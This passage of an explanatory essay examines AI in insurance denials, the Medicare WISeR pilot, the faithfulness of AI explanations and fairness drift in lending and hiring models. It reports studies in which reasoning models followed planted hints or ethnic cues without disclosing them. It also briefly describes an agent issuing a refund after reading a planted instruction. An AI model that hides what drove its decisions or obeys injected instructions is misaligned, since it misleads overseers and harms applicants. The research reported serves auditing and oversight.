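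Even if people made the final decisions, they may have had little freedom to disagree with the algorithm. Potter describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimate, and writes that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. Green warns that oversight policies can shift blame from managers, who design a system, to front-line staff with little power over it. A target like this would do that, because employees could be blamed for following a bad estimate or for departing from it.

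The complaint also alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,982 denials in place. News reports go too far in calling 90% the algorithm's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and may send in new evidence when they do.

Medicare Advantage as a whole shows a similar problem on a larger scale, though its figures cover all prior authorisation, whether or not AI was involved. In 2023, the plans denied 3.2 million requests, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed roughly 310,000 denials, while 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. If only a tenth of those were wrong, that would be about 280,000 errors, nearly as many as the appeals corrected.

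No court has decided whether the allegations against UnitedHealth are true. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith continue. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about nH Predict. UnitedHealth was still defending the case in late September. Humana, which also used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit.

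### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had rarely required approval before treatment. That changed on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. For services such as steroid injections in the spine, doctors there must either ask for approval in advance or face a review before Medicare pays. The pilot is due to end in December 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge.

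Private companies assess the requests with the help of AI. They may approve a request without a doctor's involvement, but a clinician must review every denial. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved about 58% of those that had not passed at first, so they weren't simply signing denials. The figures don't show whether physicians approved the right ones, or why the first stage did not approve so many requests that they later accepted.

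Elsewhere, the first months went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records. The records show that two companies denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of the companies, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved. CMS expected answers within 72 hours, but one answer took 83 days. The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was.

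Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports on letters in which CMS questioned Virtix's "denial patterns" and demanded that Innovaccer correct its problems. The letters show a regulator supervising its contractors, but they don't establish that patients lost care they needed. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma rancher who drove five hours to a clinic and back, learned that his usual injection needed approval, and had to repeat the trip to get it.

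The pilot has reduced treatment. Neprash and Barnett compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the pilot's first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than the researchers expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the underlying changes:

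| Service | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the drop in the other two rows. The records also include patients with other insurance, so the effect on Medicare patients alone may have been larger. The effect weakened in the second three months.

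The drop doesn't show that the AI or its reviewers made good decisions. Doctors may have stopped asking for some treatments because the paperwork wasn't worth it, in which case nobody judged the patient's need. Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, CMS could ask independent doctors to assess a random sample of approvals and denials, and follow patients whose doctors never sent a request.

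The companies also have a financial interest in denying requests. CMS pays them for denials that survive resubmission and appeal, based on the average cost of the service. EFF reports that a poor quality score reduces the payment rate by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands. If it denies 160 of every 1,000 requests and all the denials stand, it earns $16,000. If it denies 250 instead, loses 30 of them on resubmission or appeal, and takes the full 10% cut, it earns 220 × $90 = $19,800. The stronger deterrent is removal, which CMS can impose on a company that is often wrong, according to a question-and-answer sheet posted by Warren County, New Jersey.

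Perhaps few patients reach an appeal. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that a doctor who receives a denial can appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim. The doctor can resubmit the request first, but if that fails, someone has to risk the cost of the treatment. Patients who can't take that risk go without the treatment, and the company keeps its payment even if the denial was wrong.

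Congress could still end the pilot. In June, a House committee approved a spending bill that would have barred funding for it, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance to block the pilot's funding.

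## Do explanations of AI agents report what drove the decision?

An officer who reviews a rejected loan usually starts with the reasons on file. If they cite low income but the agent based its decision on something else, she will check the payslip, confirm that the income is low and uphold the rejection. The applicant may then spend a year trying to earn more, even though income did not cause the rejection. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what caused the decision. An unfaithful explanation can still be clear, plausible and consistent with every fact in the file, so nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it.

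### Feature attribution for a single score

Even for an ordinary scoring model, two attribution methods can give different reasons for the same score. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They counted how many of the top inputs two methods had in common, and how many held the same rank. Suppose one method ranks an applicant's main problems as debt payments, card use and missed payments, while another ranks them as card use, debt payments and time in the job. The lists share two of three inputs, but neither input has the same rank in both. Missed payments would appear on the applicant's notice only if the lender used the first method.

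The explanation methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs, than on COMPAS data, which has seven. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements at work. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it. In a later survey, practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

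A lender has to send the applicant one list of reasons, even when LIME and SHAP produce different ones. The disagreement doesn't prove either method wrong, because LIME looks at similar files and SHAP compares the file with a baseline. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often, and using explanations alongside other checks. This would make the lender's notice less arbitrary, though two methods can also agree on a wrong reason.

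When inputs are correlated, equally accurate models can also give different explanations. If income and rent carry almost the same information, one model may rely mostly on income and another on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and always put one input ahead of the other. A lender could therefore give identical applicants different main reasons before and after retraining its model. Both reasons could be correct, because each describes the model that made that decision. The lender could also list the two inputs as tied.

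The most serious objection concerns what applicants do with the reasons. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods whose contributions add up to the difference from a baseline, as SHAP's do. They proved that for flexible models, including most neural networks, such a method may be no better than guessing at predicting what would happen if an input changed. Two invented models that use only card use show why:

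| Card use | Default risk, model A | Default risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (typical) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 90% (the applicant) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SHAP contribution of card use | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The contribution is the same because SHAP compares only the applicant's 90% with the typical 35%. With a cut-off of 0.40, an applicant who pays her cards down to 80% would get the loan under model A, but her predicted risk would rise under model B.

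The theorem describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on real data and found SHAP close to random guessing on questions like this one. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. A monotonic constraint would rule out model B, since paying down a card could then never raise the risk, though it might not lower it. SHAP's arithmetic is correct in both columns, but it is a mistake to read a contribution as advice. For what-if questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of changing the input and running the model again.

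All of this assumes an honest lender. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a developer can build a model that decides by race or gender alone while both methods attribute its decisions to harmless factors. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. Researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). The decisions are still biased, so comparing approval rates by race or gender could expose the bias.

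### Why agents are harder to explain

A scoring model turns one set of inputs into one score, whereas an agent produces a sequence:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

At each step, an AI agent takes an action given the information it has and receives a result. A list of the scoring model's most important inputs explains only one step.

The cause of a bad action may also lie several steps earlier, like the stored memory that led to the refund Qian and colleagues traced. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an agent that issues a refund because a message contains a planted instruction. The refund call moves the money, but the agent decided to issue the refund one step earlier.

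Rerunning a model can also produce a different output. Even if developers set a language model to always choose the most probable next word, its output may vary on a vendor's shared servers, because tiny rounding differences depend on how many requests the server processes together. Some leading models don't accept this setting. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed produced identical output each time.

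Finally, different companies may own different parts of the system. The invented lender might buy its language model from one vendor and its payslip reader from another. If the payslip reader skips a line and returns an income of $3,100, the language model's explanation may accurately cite that figure, but it can't mention the skipped line because the model never received it. The lender can log what passes between the parts, but it can't inspect them or stop a vendor from changing one. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that firms should design agents to be explainable from the start, instead of adding explanations after something goes wrong.

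### The Vector Institute comparison

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared attribution with a method that examines the whole trace. They began with a task that suits attribution, classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT from their words. They made small changes to the data and measured how well the ranking of important words held, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Logistic regression, which needs a separate explanation less, scored 0.86, and a small neural network scored 0.61. The score measures only stability, so an explanation that is consistently wrong could still score highly.

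For agents, the researchers used 50 airline customer service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and 33 tasks that required searching the web. OpenAI's o4-mini ran the airline agent and GPT-4.1 the web agent. GPT-5 then read each trace, without being told whether the task had succeeded, and marked six kinds of fault. The airline results were:

| Fault | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
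|---|---|---|
| Lost track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Took actions that didn't fit the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Departed from its plan | 21% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Failed to notice or repair an error | 68% | 68% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

An agent loses track of the state when its working information no longer matches the facts. The lender's agent would lose track if it kept using an income of $3,100 after the bank statements showed $3,900. This fault was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The airline agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs with the fault and 73.5% of runs without it. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because those agents attempted more complicated actions and recovered from their mistakes. In the web tasks, the agent chose the wrong tool in 48% of failures and in none of the successes,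 but it succeeded only twice.

The researchers then tried attribution on the same airline runs. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no marks, trained a small model to predict success from the marks, and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked fit with the goal first, followed by state tracking and correct tool use. The ranking reasonably summarizes what mattered across all the runs, but it couldn't locate the error in any single run. The comparison is somewhat unfair to attribution because the six marks don't show when anything happened. The agentic attribution method of Qian and colleagues avoids this problem by scoring the parts of the trace itself.

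The paper's figures also appear inconsistent. Its state-tracking rates match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but elsewhere it reports 22 failures and 28 successes. Even if 19 and 31 are right, the gap between the rates is only about two and a half standard errors. Across six independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one gap that large about 8% of the time. The agent attempted each task once, and a single AI judge marked every trace. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best AI judges identified the step responsible for a failure about 14% of the time, though noticing that a fault occurred is easier. The results are also correlations, as Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge. A difficult task could make an agent both lose track of the state and fail.

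The paper proposes that every explanation come in a "Minimal Explanation Packet" that also contains the evidence behind it and the results of checks on its reliability. For the loan, the packet might include the results of rerunning the file, so a reviewer could see whether anyone had tested the stated reason. The researchers did not study whether such packets help reviewers find more mistakes.

### Whether the written reasoning names its causes

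Many agents write out a chain of thought before they act, but this reasoning may not report what drove the decision. In one 2023 test, Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then leaned towards (A) on new questions, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. In 2025, Chen and other researchers working with Anthropic planted hints in questions for newer models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The rate at which models disclosed the hints was as low as 25%, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026).

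Young tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer. The models gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint 10,506 times. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. The share of cases with such words only in the reasoning ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. A lender that saves only an agent's final statement could therefore lose most of the evidence of what influenced the decision.

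These rates are rough because Young searched for keywords, and a word such as "pattern" can appear without any admission that the hint mattered. Some models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Young notes that the detection method alone can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

A better test compares what changes the decision with what the explanation mentions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simple standard: an explanation should mention an added fact if, and only if, adding the fact changes the decision. Suppose a lender adds a sentence about the applicant's religion to 100 files. The decision changes in 20 of them, and the explanation mentions religion in 5 of those 20. It also mentions religion in 8 of the 80 files where the decision stays the same. The correlation between influence and mention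 is:

(5 × 72 − 15 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 13 × 87) = 0.18

A set of explanations would score 1 if it were perfectly faithful, and 0 if what it mentioned had no relation to what influenced the decisions. The paper uses this measure as a training reward so that models learn to disclose what affected them.

### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for undisclosed influences on loan, hiring and university admission decisions. A language model read a few files and suggested features that might matter, such as gender or a formal writing style. Another model wrote two versions of each file for a paired test. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reasoned about each version and answered yes or no. The researchers counted a feature as an undisclosed bias if it had a statistically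 reliable effect and the models cited it in their reasoning in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

They found 52 such biases, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. In one loan application, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him when the file described him as Caucasian, treating the income as a sign of possible fraud, but approved the loan when the file described him as African American, citing a "strong income level." Across the loan files, describing the applicant as a member of an ethnic minority raised this model's approval rate by six percentage points, yet its reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs of files where the decision changed.

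The janitor's case is weak evidence by itself, because the models' answers vary at random and the two decisions might have differed anyway. Randomness also affects the disclosure rate, since an explanation shouldn't cite ethnicity when chance changed the decision. Suppose the decision changed in favour of the minority version in 8% of pairs and against it in 2%. If the 2% were due to chance, about another 2% in the other direction probably were too, which leaves 6 of the 10 percentage points due to ethnicity. A model that always disclosed ethnicity's influence would then cite it in about 60% of the changed pairs, so a disclosure rate of 1.7% is still far too low.

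All the reported gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minorities. A lender could still face a disparate treatment claim over these effects, and an auditor who read only the reasoning would see ordinary remarks about income and debt. Google's two Gemma models also approved more loans when the application used formal language or showed good English. Neither is a protected trait, but both could be proxies for national origin. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic traits much more often than the other models, sometimes to call them irrelevant. The method counts even those mentions as disclosure, so Grok's short list of undisclosed biases doesn't show that its decisions were fairer.

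The loan files were synthetic, and a change meant to affect one feature may have affected others. About a third of the effects also had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, though the calculation behind those intervals was less sensitive than the paired test the researchers used to detect effects. The newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested showed no reliable differences by name, so the effects may be smaller now. Arcuschin and colleagues also did not test agents with tools. Ethnicity might influence whom such an agent asks for documents, and the agent might then never mention it in the final decision.

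### Evidence in favour of self-explanations

Other research finds that models' explanations do contain information about how they decide. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with planted hints rely on a weakness that better models won't have. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions on similar cases.

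The researchers collected decisions and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, income and other subjects. Five other models then predicted each decision on the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

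If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have access to some information about their own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car continue towards four men and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved to save the women. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race or sex did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models they tested mostly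 had trouble describing complicated reasoning, and were not hiding social bias.

These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. If ethnicity changes 3 decisions in 100, an explanation that covers income and debt but omits ethnicity, the one influence the law forbids, can still predict nearly all the others, so it would score well on Mayne's measure. A lender can reasonably use a model's explanation to decide what to check first, but it needs other evidence before it puts those reasons in an adverse action notice.

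Some credit researchers use SHAP to check whether a language model's explanation reports what drove its decision. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares the model's explanation with the inputs that SHAP identifies as influential. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes a similar comparison for loan repayment and bankruptcy. A mismatch is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the explanation or SHAP is wrong.

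### Changing the cause and running the agent again

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it cites, run the agent again several times, and see whether the decision changes, as with a suspected stored note. Suppose the hypothetical lender's rejection notice cites an income of $3,100. The lender changes the figure to $3,900 just before the agent uses it, and runs the unchanged file the same number of times for comparison. If the agent rejects the application in 90% of the unchanged runs and 40% of the altered ones, income affected the decision. If the rejection rate stays near 90%, either the stated reason is wrong or another reason would have been enough without it.

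Shah's software does this for any step of an agent's run. It can replace a tool result, edit the agent's history, force a different action, substitute another language model, or have the agent choose again. Other researchers alter the agent's reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of the reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns everything after it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edits a checklist that the model wrote before deciding. Suppose the lender changes "income verified: no" to "yes" on such a checklist. If the agent still rejects the applicant for unverified income, the checklist didn't drive the decision.

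The cost of testing depends on the size of the effect. The lender needs about 11 runs of each version to detect a fall in rejections from 90% to 40%, by the usual sample-size formula. Detecting a difference of 3.4 percentage points, the average in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, would take about 3,400 runs of each version if the rejection rate were near 50%. The airline agent in the Vector Institute comparison cost about 23 cents a run. At that price, the 66 runs needed to test five possible reasons for one rejection would cost about $15, while testing a single file for a 3.4-point bias would cost over $1,500.

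A lender could afford to run the $15 test on disputed decisions and a random sample of others. Paired tests across many files would be better for finding small biases. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043 on their whole study, about $97 for each bias they found.

The test has several weaknesses. One arises when a file contains two reasons that are each sufficient for rejection. Suppose the agent rejects anyone with either two missed payments or debt payments above 40% of income, and an applicant has both problems. Correcting only one doesn't change the decision, so a test that corrects one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that even a faithful explanation can be useless to this applicant, who fixes the problem it names and gets rejected again. The lender can test combinations, but five reasons have 32 combinations, and testing them all raises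 the cost to about $80 a file.

Early steps can look more important than they are. If the agent repeats step 1, it also repeats every later step, and the result may change because of a different choice at step 2. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. If repeating step 1 or step 2 lowers the rejection rate but repeating step 3 doesn't, the agent committed to rejection at step 2.

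When it takes two mistakes together to cause a failure, Shah divides the responsibility with the same Shapley formula that SHAP uses. In a simulated case where two steps were equally responsible, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each. Shah has checked the method only on simulations with known causes, so its accuracy on real loan files is unknown.

The lender also can't release money or send a rejection letter on each of 50 reruns, so it has to replay saved tool results. But if the agent requests bank statements in a rerun that it didn't request originally, there is no saved result to return. The lender would have to get the statements from the applicant or invent some, and if it invented them, the outcome would depend on what they said. The lender would need the same version of the language model too, and the vendor may have withdrawn it by the time the applicant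 complains.

The altered file also has to make sense. If the lender changes the recorded income to $3,900 but leaves a payslip showing $3,100, the agent may reject the file because the figures conflict. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate features after a quality check found that the edits changed too much else in the files.

Rerunning can test only the causes that someone thinks to try. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to suggest causes, though their method also accepts suggestions from people. A loan officer who has handled complaints from one employer's staff might guess that the agent misreads that employer's payslips, which a language model may not think to suggest.

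## Do fairness tests and fixes still hold after release?

If a lender tests its agent before release and finds no gap between groups, that result applies only to the version of the agent, the instructions and the files used in the test. The lender may later reword the instructions, the vendor may update the language model, and different people may apply. Experiments on hiring suggest that even a change that seems unrelated to race or sex can bring out a bias that the test missed.

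### A hiring test that failed when it became realistic

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide whom to interview. They used 111 real IT résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

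Interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about two percentage points or less when the prompt contained little else. The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap across all the tests was about 12 points, and every gap that emerged favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men.

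This happened even with the instructions against bias still in the prompt. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore have reintroduced the bias just by becoming more selective. Deleting the praise of diversity from Meta's text made little difference, although that praise had seemed a likely cause.

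The prompts contained no detailed job descriptions, so even the realistic version was simpler than real hiring. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test an agent with the exact instructions and documents it will use at work.

### Removing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model's internal activity. As a language model reads a file, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, known as an activation. A trait such as race often corresponds to a direction, meaning a combination of these numbers that tends to be higher for one group than for the other. Their method, affine concept editing, works as follows:

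1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people of each race, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and rescale the result to length one. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Find each group's average position along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a real file, move every activation to the midpoint:

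v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation and v·u is its position along the race direction. The same steps give a gender direction.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and the two groups' averages lie at 3 and 1, so b is 2. A résumé with a Black name produces the activation (3, 1), whose position is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The edit subtracts 0.6u and leaves (2.64, 0.52). The same résumé with a White name produces (2.28, 0.04), whose position is 1.4. The edit adds 0.6u, which also gives (2.64, 0.52), so the rest of the model receives the same activation for both résumés. Real pairs differ in other directions too, so some bias can remain.

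The edit reduced the gap to under 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the clue to race on a résumé was membership of a college alumni group, although the researchers had found the direction using other signals. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two Gemma-3 models.

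A firm can make this edit only if it has access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't normally allow. It would also have to repeat the work for each new model unless a direction found in one model can be used in another. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), which tests a similar technique, leaves that question open.

Fixing one bias can also worsen others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four fixes on ten models and often found this effect across gender, profession, religion and race. These side effects are hard to predict. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that the similarity between two behaviours' internal directions explained at most 23% of the effect that changing one had on the other. Karvonen and Marks didn't test for age or disability bias,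 so an employer using their method would need to test for both.

### Results on newer models

Later studies mostly find smaller gaps in the same direction. Arcuschin and colleagues reused these résumés on seven models and found undisclosed effects of 2.7 to 5.1 points in favour of women or Black candidates. In the simulated agent tests by Morla and colleagues, one of 34 conditions fell below the four-fifths threshold. In that condition, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of candidates with White male names and 65% of those with Black female names, an impact ratio of 0.77. The ratio is imprecise because the condition used only 24 invented profiles.

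*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest comparison across model generations, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates differing only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved White names 2.1 percentage points more often. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no reliable gap. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. However, the evidence for a reversal depends on a single 2023 model, and the prompts included no careers-page text or hiring quota, so GPT-5.4-mini might show a gap in a more realistic test.

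Newer models aren't always fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured stereotypes in characters invented by five generations of OpenAI models, and found that bias often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

The result also depends on which output the tester examines. Most of the newer models in the study by Gao and colleagues favoured women for interviews. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five older models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for men than for women with the same work history. Part of that gap came from words the researchers had added to the résumés, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. An employer that tested only interview decisions would miss a gap in salary estimates.

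The order of the files can affect a model's choice, as it did in the ranking tests by Vohra and Ravikiran. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) made six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, choose between identical candidates, and all six favoured whichever came first. Suppose a model picks the group A candidate 60% of the time when A comes first, and the group B candidate 70% of the time when B comes first. A tester who always lists A first will conclude that the model favours A, but averaged over both orders, the model picks B 55% of the time.

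Some results are less fragile. Bone and colleagues found a shift against older applicants after further training, both when the prompt asked the model to choose between two people and when it asked the model to rate one.

### When the vendor changes the model

A lender can keep its prompt fixed, but it can't stop a vendor from changing the model. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how such changes affect a bias test. In the test, language models decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. The first round, in September 2025, used four models. A year later, vendors had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service used for the test.

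The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but it showed a different overall pattern of bias on identical prompts. An advantage for founders with French names, worth 0.3 standard deviations of the investment, had disappeared. The advantage for graduates of elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37. The overall change was statistically reliable (p = 0.005), but no single change was reliable after the strictest correction. The software hadn't recorded which model version was returned in 2025, so the evidence that both rounds used the same model comes from the saved code.

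Replacement models differed more. DeepSeek's older model funded graduates of elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. Attending an elite university isn't a protected trait, but a bias against a protected group could change in the same way, and a lender that checked only loan sizes would think the bias had shrunk.

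The advantage for elite graduates persisted in all 16 rounds of testing, so old results still have some value. Facchini found that vendors promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but did not give the promised notice in either of the two cases that could be checked.

Stable overall accuracy can hide changes in individual decisions. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) reports such changes between versions of credit models whose AUC stayed stable. Each version repeated its own decision in all ten runs, so rerunning the current version would not have revealed the difference. A firm's own changes to a model carry a similar risk. Tripathy and Buckmann deliberately gave a model a consistent racial bias by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer, and they cite evidence that further training for other purposes can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

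### When the same agent runs the same file again

An unchanged agent can also reach different decisions on the same case. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 agent runs on invented financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 82% of compliance alerts, but called the same tools in the same order on only 44%. On one case in a data-checking task, it reached the same decision in all three runs but asked for human help in only one. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B repeated both its decisions and its steps on every compliance alert.

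These percentages depend on the number of runs. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise, the chance that all runs agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. A lender comparing two agents should therefore use the same number of runs for each.

Repeatable outcomes alone aren't enough. In some experiments in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, groups of agents produced them largely because they gave almost every applicant the same answer.

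Changing the procedure can also change who passes, even with the same model. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared a single call to GPT-5.5 with a discussion between an employer's agent and a candidate's agent. After they matched the total number of passes on 191 borderline applications, the single call passed 43 applications in all three runs and the discussion passed 36. Only 24 applications passed every run under both procedures. The study had no demographic data, so an employer would have to test whether the switch affects some groups more than others.

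### When the applicants change

Some fairness measures survive a change in the population and others don't. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when prior shift changes the default rate within a group. Suppose a model flags 70% of future defaulters and 20% of good applicants in both groups, and the lender rejects everyone flagged. Both groups start with a default rate of 10%, and then group B's rate doubles:

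| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 10% | 20% |
| Good applicants rejected | 20% | 20% |
| All applicants approved | 75% | 70% |
| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | 28% | 47% |

The impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.93, and a flag no longer means the same risk in both groups. A lender that monitored only error rates would miss both changes, because those rates stay equal between the groups.

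*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tracked a credit model over several test years. The racial gap in approval rates ranged from 1 to 3 percentage points, and the gap among creditworthy applicants ranged from 1 to 8. The gaps shifted most in 2020 and 2021, when the data simulated a recession. Recalibrating the model by group reduced the approval gap without lowering AUC. But a US lender that used an applicant's race to adjust her score would face the same disparate treatment problem as with separate cut-offs.

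Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied two medical applications in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. They found that the data shifted in more complex ways than most research assumes. They recommend using statistical tests to find out what has changed before choosing a fix, because a fix designed for one kind of shift may fail on another.

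### What to monitor

The decision record described earlier contains most of what a lender needs for monitoring. The lender should also keep applicants' known or estimated groups in a separate file that the agent can't read. The log should mark any answer from the agent that the software couldn't read. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the software entered a default decision in those cases, and the simplified logs didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. A lender with the same design could mistake a software fault for a rise in refusals.

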